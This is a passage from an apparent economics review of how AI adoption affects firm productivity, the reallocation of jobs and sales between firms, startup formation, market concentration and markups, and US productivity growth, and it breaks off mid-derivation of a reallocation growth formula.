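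The startup experiment suggests that firms can learn some of this judgment. One hour a week of examples changed how founders used AI, and firms that had made little progress benefited as much as the others. This is some evidence for within-firm gains, because know-how that firms can learn from case studies should spread to competitors faster than the organization capital in earlier studies did. But founders admitted to a selective startup program are not typical of those who run weak firms. Startups also have few established routines to change, whereas the older American factories that McElheran and colleagues studied lost productivity when they adopted AI.

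AI probably helps well-run firms when it gives open-ended advice and weaker firms when it takes over a well-defined task. AI agents that complete whole jobs are more like the chatbot than the adviser, so they could shift the advantage toward weaker firms. But someone still has to decide which jobs to give the agents, and the control startups fell behind in making that kind of decision despite having the same tools.

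The largest gap in the evidence is about established companies. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) notes that the employers willing to run field experiments tend to be large and well resourced. The startups and Kenyan businesses are at the other extreme. Results from either group provide little evidence about an ordinary company with 200 employees and a twenty-year-old ordering system.

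### Why these trials miss effects on competitors

A randomized trial compares firms that got AI with firms in the same trial that didn't, so it doesn't show whether firms outside the trial lost customers to firms inside it. Otis and colleagues think it unlikely that their participants took business from each other, because they were scattered across a country of more than 50 million people. This makes the comparison more reliable, but it also means that nearly all of a participant's competitors were outside the data. If a salon with the AI adviser gained 15 percent by attracting customers from the salon next door, the trial would record that gain without the neighbor's loss.

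The startups' new customers may likewise have left other suppliers, and the retail platform's extra sales may have come from other websites. Business stealing could therefore account for some of the measured gains, but none of the three experiments can show how much.

The effects could also change once most firms use AI. Otis and colleagues point out that if every business improved in similar ways, competition could push down prices and profits. Customers would then receive much of the benefit, and a study of profits would understate it. Good methods could spread from AI users to their neighbors, which would raise everyone's performance but shrink the difference a trial measures. Fang and colleagues leave out how rival retailers might respond with their own prices and advertising. All three experiments were too short to show whether the firms that fell behind would eventually close.

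Researchers could measure some of these effects by randomizing whole markets. They might give an AI adviser to a fifth of the shops in some towns, four fifths in others and none in the rest, and then record every shop's sales and prices. If sales at the treated shops in the first group of towns rose 15 percent but total sales there were no higher than in towns without the adviser, the gains would have come from neighboring shops.

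## Whether jobs, sales and new businesses are moving toward AI-using firms

Without experiments that cover whole markets, researchers have to look for reallocation in records of which firms hire, sell more, open and close. AI raises aggregate productivity through reallocation only if it makes the firms that use it grow faster than their rivals, and if an extra worker produces more at those firms than at the firms that lose workers.

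Suppose firms that use AI heavily employ 20 percent of an industry's workers, and their share rises to 22 percent. This shift raises the industry's productivity by about 0.6 percent if those firms are 30 percent more productive than the rest, and not at all if they are equally productive. If their share would have reached 21.5 percent without AI, then AI accounts for only a quarter of the gain.

Babina and coauthors found that firms investing in AI in the 2010s grew faster but did not become more productive. Their growth would therefore have raised the economy's overall productivity only if they were already more productive than their rivals.

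### Companies that spend heavily on AI

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matches the AI spending of 21,559 US companies that use Ramp's payment software with employment histories from Revelio Labs, which collects online professional profiles. It counts a company as an adopter once the company has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Heavy spenders are the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee in those months, and the rest are light spenders.

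| | Non-adopters | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average number of employees | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Median headcount growth in the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Average salary | $93,800 | $103,900 | $125,700 |
| AI spending per employee per month | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Effect on headcount over 24 months | – | −0.6%* | +10.2% |

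*\*Not statistically significant. The first four rows describe adopters just before they adopted AI and non-adopters in December 2024.*

The last row compares each group with companies that later spent at a similar rate but had not yet adopted AI. The 10.2 percent is an average over the two years, and the heavy spenders' lead grew from about 2 percent after three months to 21 percent after a year and 32 percent after a year and a half. Their entry-level headcount rose by 12 percent, so there is no sign that they were replacing junior staff.

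#### Whether growing companies simply buy more AI

Heavy spenders were already growing fast before they adopted AI. Comparing them with later heavy spenders removes much of this difference, because both groups consist of fast-growing companies, but the companies may still raise money at different times. Suppose two similar startups have 20 employees each. One raises $10 million this spring, buys AI coding tools in April and hires ten people by December. The other will raise the same amount next year. The comparison would count those ten jobs as an effect of AI, although the investors' money paid for both the tools and the staff. This is a realistic concern, since venture capital firms had backed 34 percent of adopters but only about 10 percent of non-adopters.

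Heavy spenders also showed some sign of differing from the comparison companies before adoption. Their headcounts differed significantly in three of the eleven pre-adoption months that Kharazian and colleagues checked.

Some heavy spenders probably sell AI as well as use it. The spending data include computing power and pay-per-use access to AI models, which a startup has to buy whenever customers use its AI product. Growing demand for such products would raise both its AI bill and its headcount, even if AI did not improve how its own staff work. The results by industry fit this explanation. Headcount growth was statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software companies. Heavy spenders there grew by 13.4 percent, with no sign of a difference before adoption.

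A British survey provides more evidence that growth leads to adoption. In *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, Bharier, Etheridge and Morais (2026) found that 65 percent of firms expecting to grow used AI, compared with 45 percent of firms expecting to shrink. Firms that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so were also more likely to expect growth than firms with no such plans. AI could not yet have helped the firms that were still planning to adopt it, although some may have expected it to help them grow.

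Heavier AI use is not always associated with hiring, either. In the same survey, about a fifth of firms with custom-built AI (about 13 of only 65) said the AI had reduced their workforce in the past year, compared with 3 percent of firms that used only generic tools.

Even if AI caused the hiring at heavy spenders, Kharazian and colleagues did not measure sales or productivity, so the second condition remains untested. Heavy spenders paid salaries a third higher than non-adopters did, which suggests higher output per worker, but they also employed relatively more engineers, which may explain some of the gap. Hiring doesn't establish that sales grew either, because a startup can hire on investors' money well before it has the revenue to cover salaries.

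### Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found no such growth in Denmark. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, such as accountants, software developers and office clerks. They linked the answers to official records of jobs, hours and pay, and compared workplaces before and after the launch of ChatGPT.

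About 43 percent of the workplaces encouraged their staff to use chatbots. Two years after the launch, total hours worked had changed by about the same amount at these workplaces as at others, and the estimates rule out an effect of more than 2 percent. Even workplaces that also provided training and a chatbot of their own showed no detectable effect. Strict labor laws probably don't explain this, because hiring and firing cost about as little in Denmark as in the United States.

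The Danish and American results conflict less than they first appear to. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is closer to light spending on AI than to heavy spending, and light spenders in the Ramp data did not grow either. The Danish evidence is also less conclusive about jobs created and destroyed than about total hours. It rules out effects on job turnover above 0.5 percent of employment a month, but an effect of that size could still add up to 6 percent a year.

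Chatbot users changed occupations more often than other workers, and those who switched tended to move into better-paid work. But chatbot use was less strongly linked to changing workplaces, so this is not much evidence that workers are moving to employers that use AI.

### How sales can move without jobs

A firm can gain customers from AI without adding workers. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* that AI reduces demand for workers in exposed occupations but also makes the firms that adopt it more productive, which raises their demand for labor. These effects on employment largely cancel out. Job losses are also smaller when AI can do only a few of an occupation's tasks, because workers can spend more time on the others. To account for selection, Hampole and colleagues used an instrument based on which universities firms had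 hired from in the past.

Suppose a firm that adopts AI has 100 workers, 40 of them in jobs exposed to AI, and AI lets 36 people do the work of those 40. The firm then needs 96 workers. If its lower costs bring in 4 percent more business, it needs about 100 again. Its share of the industry's workers has not changed, but its share of sales has risen. A study of headcount or hours would miss this shift. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check for it because their data on firms' revenue ended in 2022.

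#### What happened at listed American companies

Acharya and colleagues found an average TFP gain of 8.9 percent among AI adopters over the three years after adoption, relative to companies that had not yet adopted AI. Adopters' employment and capital did not change significantly in that period, but their spending on research and development rose.

Acharya and colleagues estimated the effect on the whole economy by multiplying each group's change in TFP by its share of US gross domestic product (GDP). The 8.9 percent gap between adopters and non-adopters equals 8.5 log points. Non-adopters' TFP fell by 0.7 log points, so adopters' TFP rose by 7.8.

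| | Share of GDP | Change in TFP (log points) | Contribution to aggregate TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 8.72% | +7.8 | +0.68% |
| Non-adopters | 9.89% | −0.7 | −0.07% |
| Total | 18.61% | | +0.61% |

The 0.61 percent is best understood as a one-time rise in the level of productivity. Adopters' lead was about the same one and two years after adoption and only slightly larger in the third year, so the economy would not gain another 0.61 percent every year.

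The calculation holds each group's share of GDP at its 2015 level, so it leaves out reallocation. But the results suggest how those shares changed. If adopters produced 8.9 percent more relative to non-adopters with the same labor and capital, their share of the two groups' combined output rose from about 47 to 49 percent. This is a within-firm gain because no workers or machines moved between the groups, though a decomposition weighted by output might count part of it as reallocation.

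The fall in non-adopters' TFP may mean that adopters took their business, as robot users in France seem to have done, but some or all of it could come from the way TFP is calculated. Before calculating TFP, Acharya and colleagues subtract the industry average for that year from each company's output and inputs. Suppose one company in an industry of ten adopts AI and becomes 8 percent more productive, while the other nine don't change. The industry average rises by 0.8 percent, so the adopter appears to gain 7.2 percent and each of the others appears to lose 0.8 percent. If the non-adopters' decline is not real, the aggregate gain is about 0.74 percent instead of 0.61 percent.

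The sample stops in 2021, before ChatGPT, so the results may be a poor guide to how generative AI affects competition between firms.

### New firms in industries exposed to AI

*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) finds that after generative AI became widely available in late 2022, the number of new firms rose about 20 percent more in US industries with above-median exposure to AI than in those below the median. The paper measures exposure by how often people used Anthropic's Claude for the kinds of tasks an industry's workers do.

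This result comes from a commercial database that divides the economy into narrow industries. Census Bureau figures on applications to start a business, which use much broader industry groups, show a gap of only 3.8 percent, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

Because comparing industries does not show which new firms used AI, Bena and colleagues also searched startups' websites and other public sources. The share of startups using AI or selling products built on it rose sharply after 2022, and it rose most in exposed industries. Founders in those industries mostly came from companies that had been adding staff, and they did not appear to take pay cuts when they left. This makes it less likely that layoffs at technology companies pushed them into starting businesses.

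#### Smaller firms and more jobs

The entire increase was among firms that started out smaller than the median for their industry. In a separate sample of startups, those in exposed fields had about 25 percent fewer employees (about one person) by the end of their first year than they would otherwise have had. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), a study of new firms in China, found that founding teams shrank much less. In areas with more AI activity, the number of executives at a new firm fell by about 0.8 percent after ChatGPT came out.

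Bena and colleagues found that the increase in the number of young firms more than offset their smaller size. In exposed industries, employment at firms less than two years old rose by 7.4 percent relative to other industries, and average pay at these firms rose by about 5 percent. Employment at older firms did not change significantly.

This is good evidence of more jobs at young firms, but weaker evidence of more jobs overall. If firms this young employ 3 percent of an industry's workers, their extra jobs amount to about 0.2 percent of its employment. An equal loss at older firms would probably be too small to detect. *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, the UNC Kenan-Flagler business school's summary of another study, reports that jobs created at new startups broadly offset those lost at existing ones.

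More jobs at young firms would raise aggregate productivity only if those firms were more productive than the ones the workers would otherwise have joined. Bena and colleagues did not measure productivity. Higher pay suggests that the young firms may be more productive, but new firms are often less productive than established ones at first, as in Slovenian manufacturing.

### Whether small startups will grow

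Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning, who also worked on the INSEAD startup experiment, found in *AI-Native Firms* (2026) that among companies from the startup program Y Combinator, those built around AI had 25 percent fewer employees than other startups of the same age in the same industry. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports a gap of 12 percent in a broader sample of venture-backed companies. Kim and Koning also found that startups built around AI had a higher share of engineers, fewer managers and a lower share of entry-level workers, yet investors valued them about as highly as other startups.

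The difference in size seems to come from making AI part of the product, not from employees working faster. Buteau, summarizing the paper, reports that startups whose job advertisements mentioned tools such as ChatGPT were no smaller than others. A company that designs presentations for clients needs more designers as it wins more work, whereas Gamma, whose customers make presentations with its AI software, serves millions of users with about 30 employees.

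A startup like this could therefore take a large share of sales with few employees. If investors value it as highly as a rival with a third more employees, they may expect it to produce a third more per worker. Suppose the investors are right, and such startups eventually win a tenth of an industry's sales. The startups would need only 7.7 percent of the industry's workers, and the industry's productivity would be about 2.6 percent higher than without them. But valuations reflect investors' hopes, and many of these companies may never produce that much.

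There is little evidence yet on how many of these startups will grow. Their headcount stays lower for at least three years after they leave Y Combinator. Bena and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of startups selling AI-based products have low reliance on outside models. Renting models makes it cheap to start a company, but competitors can rent the same ones, and the supplier can raise its prices or launch a rival product.

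Many founders may never have planned to build a large company. The increase in new firms was greatest in places with little venture capital, and founders in exposed industries became less likely to list fundraising among their skills. A consultant who can now run a business alone with AI counts as a new firm, but may not want to take over other firms' markets. However, Bharier and colleagues found that the British firms where AI did at least as many tasks as people were mostly small, growing fast and planning to hire, though there were only about a dozen of them.

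### Takeovers and closures

Some promising startups will never become large independent companies because another company buys them first. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), a working paper from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, reports that large established companies frequently acquire AI startups. A takeover can spread a technology faster than the startup could alone, for example if a company with 10,000 employees buys a 15-person startup and gives all its staff the startup's software. Company data would then show a within-firm gain. But if the buyer shelves the software to protect its own product, the takeover prevents reallocation.

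None of these studies measures whether firms that don't use AI are more likely to close, or whether AI-using firms take over their customers and workers. The data often leave out firms that have closed. Kharazian and colleagues include a company only in the months when it was active. The Danish survey reached people who had jobs in mid-2024, so it missed workplaces that had already shut down.

Leaving out closures can also make firms that use AI look more successful than they are. Suppose ten such firms have 20 workers each, and nine grow by 20 percent while one closes. Data without the closure would show 20 percent growth, but the group's total employment has risen only 8 percent. Leaving out closures also overstates growth among firms without AI, so the error in the comparison could go either way.

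### How much activity has moved

The studies of jobs give a rough upper estimate of how much reallocation could have added so far. Heavy spenders in the Ramp data are so small that they employed only about 2 percent of the sample's workers, so their growth of 10.2 percent means about 4,500 extra jobs among roughly 2.5 million. The table generously assumes that AI caused all of the growth and that the growing firms are 50 percent more productive than the ones losing workers.

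| Where jobs may have moved | Share of workers who moved | Gain in average productivity |
|---|---|---|
| US companies that spend heavily on AI | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots | At most 0.5% | At most 0.2% |
| Young firms in exposed US industries | 0.2% | 0.1% |

*The second row assumes that workplaces encouraging chatbots employ half of the workers, and the third that young firms employ 3 percent.*

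These gains are smaller than the 0.6 to 0.7 percent that Acharya and colleagues attribute to changes inside firms, though that estimate covers different companies and an earlier period. The table covers only jobs, and sales may have shifted more than jobs. Even so, nobody has yet shown that AI has shifted much activity toward more productive firms.

The growth in new businesses is the most likely source of a larger effect, but it would take time. If the delay were six to nine years, as it was in American high-tech industries in the 1990s, firms that opened in 2023 would begin to raise productivity growth between 2029 and 2032.

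## What industry data show about AI, concentration and markups

Sales can move from one firm to another without any workers moving, so studies of jobs miss some reallocation. Part of it can show up in data on concentration, the share of an industry's sales that its largest firms hold. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. If an industry's leader has 40 percent of sales and four rivals have 15 percent each, the HHI is 40² + 4 × 15² = 2,500. If the leader then takes two percentage points from each rival, the HHI rises to 2,980.

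Concentration depends on the sizes of firms' market shares, regardless of which firms hold them. Suppose an industry's leader has 40% of sales and four rivals have 15% each, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 2,500. If the leader and one rival swapped places, a quarter of the industry's sales would move between firms, but the HHI would still be 2,500. Flat concentration is therefore weak evidence against reallocation.

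### AI investment and concentration in the 2010s

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, found that US industries with more AI investment became more concentrated between 2010 and 2018. As noted earlier, the study also found that AI investors grew faster without becoming more productive. It covers listed companies outside the technology sector and measures AI investment by the share of employees whose résumés show AI skills. When that share grew by one standard deviation more, a company's sales grew by about 20 percent more and its employment by 18 percent more. The growth began two to three years after the investment and was much stronger at companies that were already large.

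These companies grew mainly by launching new products. They registered about 13 percent more trademarks and received about 23 percent more patents on products, but no more patents on production processes. Their costs rose about as much as their sales. In most of the economic models described earlier, AI users instead win customers because their costs fall.

In Babina and colleagues' study of 275 industries, one standard deviation more growth in AI staff was associated with a rise of 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points in the largest company's share of sales. It was also associated with about 17 percent higher total industry sales, so firms that invested in AI did not grow entirely at the expense of listed rivals in the same industry. Babina and colleagues could not tell whether these firms took customers from other industries. The increase in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market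 concentration, was larger in Economic Census data, which include private firms.

### The weaker link since 2019

Firooz and colleagues repeated the industry analysis, extending it to 2025 and using a different measure of AI investment, the share of a company's job advertisements that list AI skills. The table shows how much more each outcome changed in industries where AI hiring grew one standard deviation more.

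| Outcome | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest company's share of sales | +0.081 (8.1 points) | +0.001* |
| Log of HHI | +0.262 (about 30%) | +0.006* |
| Log of average markup | +0.052 (about 5%) | +0.042 (about 4%) |

*\*Not statistically significant. The markup estimate for 2010–2018 is significant only at the 10 percent level.*

The link between AI hiring and concentration disappears in the later period, even though AI hiring grew faster. Firooz and colleagues suggest that something offset large firms' advantage. In their model, the offset comes from smaller firms adopting AI and winning back sales.

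The data do not establish that large firms' advantage has gone. The 8.1-point estimate for the early period is about four to six times the one that Babina and colleagues found for the same years, and the estimate for the later period could plausibly lie anywhere between about −3 and +3 points. The later data therefore rule out a link as strong as 8.1 points but not one of 1.4 to 2.2 points. (The comparison is rough, because a standard deviation is a different amount of AI in each study.)

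Job advertisements may also have become a worse guide to AI use. A small firm that subscribes to an AI service doesn't need to advertise for a machine learning engineer, so a measure based on advertisements misses it. According to the Kansas City Fed, the consulting firm Deloitte posted the most advertisements for AI pricing jobs. A consulting firm may hire such people to set prices for its clients, in which case the measure attributes the AI use to the wrong industry. Advertisements also don't show whether the AI is for cutting costs or creating products. Only four of the 44 firm-level studies reviewed in *From the firm- to the application-level* record what firms use AI for.

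The analysis is also limited to fewer than 90 industries in each period, and it includes only listed companies, so it would miss a private startup that took sales from all of them. The later period is two years shorter and includes the pandemic, which changed sales in many industries for reasons unrelated to AI. All of these results are correlations. For example, mergers could make an industry more concentrated, and the merged companies might then have the money to hire AI staff.

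### When cheaper computing helps small firms

Evidence from China suggests that a technology's effect on concentration depends on how firms pay for it. Lu, Phillips and Yang (2025), in *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration*, studied what happened after China let Amazon, Microsoft and other foreign cloud providers into the market in 2013. The price of computing over the internet fell sharply. They compared industries by how many of their firms had described their business in 2012 with words related to cloud computing, such as "online" and "software", or to AI, such as "algorithms" and "automation". The effects below are for an industry with one standard deviation more of such firms.

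| Outcome after 2013 | Cloud computing | AI |
|---|---|---|
| HHI, based on sales | −19% to −28% | +10% to +14% |
| Number of new firms | +13% to +25% | No significant change |
| Chance that a small firm closes | +18% | +1% |
| Chance that a large firm closes | +12% | −22% |

Cloud computing lets a firm rent servers as needed instead of buying them, which turns a fixed cost into a variable one and makes it easier to start small. AI at the time required a firm to collect data and hire specialists, and large firms could spread those costs over more sales. In a separate sample of listed Chinese companies, Lu and colleagues found that fixed assets fell relative to income when companies adopted cloud computing and rose when they adopted AI.

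A firm that now rents an AI model and pays for each use has costs more like those of a firm using cloud computing in 2013 than those of a firm that builds its own model. The Chinese result for cloud computing may therefore be the better guide to how rented AI affects concentration, while the result for AI may apply more to firms that build their own.

The AI measure is crude, though. It relies on firms' registered descriptions, which list what they sell, so a maker of automated machinery counts as much as a firm that uses AI. Most industries with many AI-related firms but few cloud-related ones were in manufacturing, so anything else that happened to Chinese manufacturing after 2013 could have affected the estimates.

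Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026), in *Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?*, find that cheaper computing favored large firms and better data processing favored small ones. They explain this with a model in which cheaper computing relieves the information overload of firms that have more raw data than they can process, while firms whose data are already processed need less computing power. For example, if one insurer has 10 million old claims and another has 10,000, cheap computing lets the large insurer train a good model on its claims, but the small one still has too few. A language model that already reads claims well is useful to both.

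Cheap computing may have raised concentration where firms used it to analyze their own data and lowered it where they used it to replace their own servers. That would make the results of Mihet and colleagues, which cover 2000 to 2023, consistent with the Chinese results. The weaker American link after 2019 would also fit the arrival in 2017 of the transformer, the design behind large language models.

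### Why markups may be rising

After 2019, AI hiring in US industries was still linked to rising markups but no longer to concentration. Firooz and colleagues averaged the changes in individual companies' markups across each industry, so the increase reflects companies raising their own markups, not sales moving to companies whose markups were already high. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, individual firms' markups eventually fall as efficient firms compete with each other in more markets, but there is no sign of that yet. Rising markups would also slow the reallocation of market share, because firms would pass on less of their savings from AI to customers.

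The measured increase may not mean higher profits, because Firooz and colleagues estimate markups from the ratio of sales to the cost of goods sold, which leaves out overheads. For example, a company with $100 of sales and $60 of production costs might replace $5 of production wages with $5 of software that its accountants record as overhead. The ratio would rise by 9 percent, from 1.67 to 1.82, while profit stayed the same. The company's actual markup would also rise if the software had a fixed price, because its marginal cost would fall, but if the company paid for each use, only the accounting would change.

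The evidence on markups for the 2010s is also inconsistent. Babina and colleagues report that markups did not change at companies that invested in AI.

#### Using AI to set prices

AI could also raise markups directly, by helping companies find out what customers will pay. In *The rise of AI pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified companies that advertised pricing jobs involving AI skills. The share of advertised pricing jobs that involved AI skills rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024, but peaked at only 1.5 percent. Larger and more productive companies were more likely to advertise these jobs. Companies that advertised them also had faster growth in sales, employment and markups, and these links were stronger for larger companies.

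The January 2026 Kansas City Fed article, which two of the same researchers co-wrote, reports that when the AI share of a company's pricing jobs rose by one percentage point, its sales grew by just over 1 percent more, its markup by 0.3 percent more and its employment by nearly 3 percent more. If all three figures describe the same companies, their sales per worker fell relative to other companies'. Their expansion would then be poor evidence that activity was moving to firms that AI had made more productive. But fast-growing companies may hire more of every kind of specialist, so the figures don't measure what AI pricing caused.

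Better pricing can raise a company's revenue without raising its output. Suppose a shop has 100 customers and pays $4 for each item. Half of the customers would pay up to $10 and the rest up to $8. If the shop has to charge everyone the same price, it makes the most profit at $8. If AI can tell the customers apart, the shop charges half of them $10, and its revenue and average markup both rise by 12.5 percent while it sells the same 100 items. But if the second group would pay only $5, the shop would charge everyone $10 without AI and sell 50 items, and AI pricing would let it sell 100.

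### What a rise in concentration can mean

An industry can become more concentrated because its best firm expands or because something shuts out that firm's rivals. In the hypothetical example below, the leader's share grows by the same amount whether AI has cut its costs or customers now find it hard to move their data to a competitor.

| | Before | Leader becomes more efficient | Leader shuts rivals out |
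|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's share of units sold | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Leader's cost per unit | $8.00 | $7.00 | $8.00 |
| Leader's price | $10.00 | $9.40 | $10.70 |
| Leader's markup | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Units the industry sells | 100 | 104 | 96 |

Concentration and markups can rise both when an efficient leader expands and when a leader excludes its rivals. The efficient leader's markup rises because it keeps part of its cost saving, while the excluding leader's rises because its customers have fewer alternatives. Prices and output distinguish the two cases, and it also helps to know which firms close. In the American steel industry, the mills that closed were mostly the less productive ones, as one would expect if efficient firms were expanding. Exclusion is more likely if productive rivals are closing or new firms have stopped opening.

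Product-level markups can also help. *Data and Market Power* (2022), by Jan Eeckhout and Laura Veldkamp, shows that markups can follow different trends at the product, firm and industry levels, because data also change which goods a firm makes. Suppose a company sells plain chairs at a markup of 1.1 and adjustable ones at 1.5. If its data show that more customers want adjustable chairs and it makes more of them, its customers are better off. Its average markup also rises, even though neither product's markup has changed.

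In the United States in the 2010s, sales and employment rose in the industries that invested most in AI, and the growing companies were launching products. This looks more like companies expanding than shutting out competitors, but Babina and colleagues measured sales in dollars, so part of the increase could reflect higher prices. In China, large firms in AI-related industries became less likely to close, which could mean that they were more efficient or that they faced less competition.

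BIAC's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a submission to the OECD from its business advisory group, argues that it is premature to assume AI will concentrate the markets that use it. BIAC has an interest in that conclusion because it represents companies that competition rules would affect, but the weak American results since 2019 are consistent with its argument.

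### AI suppliers and the firms that use AI

Concentration among companies that sell AI is separate from concentration among companies that use it. Three suppliers could sell nearly all AI models while thousands of accounting firms competed on equal terms with the same tools. Suppliers' market power depends partly on data. In *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research, Gans (2024) concludes that a key factor is whether firms can trade data. If they can, a newcomer can buy the data it needs to compete.

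The prices AI developers charge still affect competition among the firms that use AI. In the model by Firooz and colleagues, each developer charges 50 percent more than its marginal cost. New developers entering the market do not reduce this markup, but they give users more varieties of AI to combine. If marginal costs stayed the same, doubling the number of developers would lower the effective price of AI by about 29 percent.

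How suppliers charge for AI also affects which firms benefit most. Suppose AI saves a firm 50 cents on each order it handles, and reorganizing to use it costs $30,000 a year. If the supplier charges 20 cents per order, the firm saves 30 cents on each and needs 100,000 orders a year to break even. With a flat fee of $20,000 a year instead, the break-even point would be the same, but a firm with a million orders would pay only 2 cents per order. Flat fees therefore favor large users. Regulating these charges is difficult. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) find in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* that capping one of two fees shifts profits to the other.

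The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology", that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If the 20-cent charge fell at that rate and nothing else changed, the threshold would move as follows.

| | AI price per order | Saving per order | Orders needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
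| Now | 20 cents | 30 cents | 100,000 |
| After one year | 1.5 cents | 48.5 cents | About 62,000 |
| After two years | 0.1 cents | 49.9 cents | About 60,000 |

In the first year, firms with between 62,000 and 100,000 orders start to benefit from AI, while a firm with a million orders saves another $185,000. In the model by Firooz and colleagues, these two effects push concentration in opposite directions. By the second year, AI costs almost nothing, so further price cuts bring in hardly any new adopters. Firms with fewer than 60,000 orders will adopt AI only if reorganizing becomes cheaper or AI becomes more useful. The best models may also cost much more than older ones of a fixed quality, and large firms can justify that cost more easily.

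## National productivity data and how fast AI growth could arrive

Growth in output per hour has sped up across the US economy, as we would expect if AI had already made most firms much more productive or moved a lot of activity to the most productive ones. But the improvement began before many firms used generative AI, and national figures do not separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that changed after the pandemic.

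### American productivity since 2022

In his August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson calculates that US labor productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and by about 2.2 percent a year after mid-2022. He sets aside the jump and fall during the pandemic, which he thinks was mostly a measurement problem. Ten years at the faster rate would leave GDP per person about 7 percent higher than ten years at the slower one. Productivity grew even faster between 1995 and 2004, by nearly 3 percent a year.

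The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) finds that productivity grew 2.1 percent a year in the current business cycle, from late 2019 to mid-2026, against 1.5 percent in the previous one. Quarterly growth varies much more. According to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent that quarter, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* covers the year to the same quarter. If productivity grew 2.1 percent over that year, the three earlier quarters averaged an annual rate of only about 1.6 percent, so there is no clear sign yet that productivity growth is speeding up further as AI spreads.

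Federal Reserve Board staff conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes, although they expect large effects eventually. Syverson also thinks AI is unlikely to have started the pickup on its own. Spending on AI was still small at the time, while people were changing jobs and starting businesses at an unusually high rate. If that turnover was the cause, part of the pickup came from reallocation that had little to do with AI. He adds that AI may be contributing by now, and that this becomes more plausible the longer productivity growth stays high.

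Erik Brynjolfsson is more confident. He estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He argued that the economy was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", when that investment pays off. His main evidence was a revision to the official jobs figures, which cut the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If fewer people produced the same output, each must have produced more. But the roughly 400,000 jobs removed by the revision are only about a quarter of a percent of US employment, so the revision alone adds about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth.

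The official productivity figures came out later and were lower than Brynjolfsson's estimate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised down the hours people had worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised measured productivity. Even so, Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, which reprints the Bureau's release, gives average productivity growth of 2.1 percent for 2025. Brynjolfsson's argument also relied on strong output growth. Forecasters had expected GDP to grow at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the last quarter, but business output grew at only 1.5 percent. He had cautioned that several more periods of growth would be needed to confirm a trend.

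Ma also quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who wrote that AI "is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Slow growth would not prove that AI has little effect, because official figures could understate its effect for more than a decade if the productivity J-curve applies to AI.

### Why sector data cannot separate the two channels

If AI explains the pickup, productivity should have accelerated most in the sectors that use AI most. Syverson tested this by comparing each sector's contribution to national productivity growth in 2019–25 with its contribution in 2007–19. Sectors with more AI use improved more on average, but the link is weak enough that it could be due to chance. The main exception is retail, where AI use is low and productivity accelerated sharply. Excluding retail more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson warns that there is little statistical justification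 for doing so.

Çakır Melek and Miller found a clearer link between AI use and how fast an industry's productivity was growing. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, productivity grew about two points faster per year in industries where AI adoption was ten percentage points higher. But an industry such as software could have both high AI use and fast productivity growth without one causing the other. AI use explains almost none of the change in industries' contributions since the 2010s. The pickup was also narrow, as the weakest industries, which together produce about 64 percent of value added, contributed nothing on balance.

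Even a strong link would not show whether productivity rose within firms or through reallocation between them. Suppose two industries each have two firms with the same number of workers, one producing 120 units per worker and the other 80. In the first industry, AI makes both firms 10 percent more productive. In the second, neither firm improves, but the more productive firm's share of workers rises from half to three quarters. Average productivity rises from 100 to 110 units per worker in both industries.

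Reallocation could also weaken the link between AI use and productivity growth across sectors. If one retailer used AI so well that it took over much of its rivals' business, retail would combine low AI adoption with fast productivity growth, as it does in Syverson's data. Those data are not evidence that this happened, because chains could be taking over from weaker stores for reasons unrelated to AI, as they did in the 1990s.

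### How fast reallocation could raise growth

Since the data cannot yet show how fast reallocation is happening, it is useful to calculate how fast it could happen. Let s be the share of workers at AI-intensive firms, meaning those that have redesigned their work around AI. If employment at these firms grows g faster per year than at other firms, the ratio s/(1 − s) grows at the rate g, so

ds/dt = g × s × (1 − s)

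The share rises slowly at first because there are few AI-intensive firms to expand, and slowly at the end because few workers are left to move. Going from a share s₀ to a share s₁ takes

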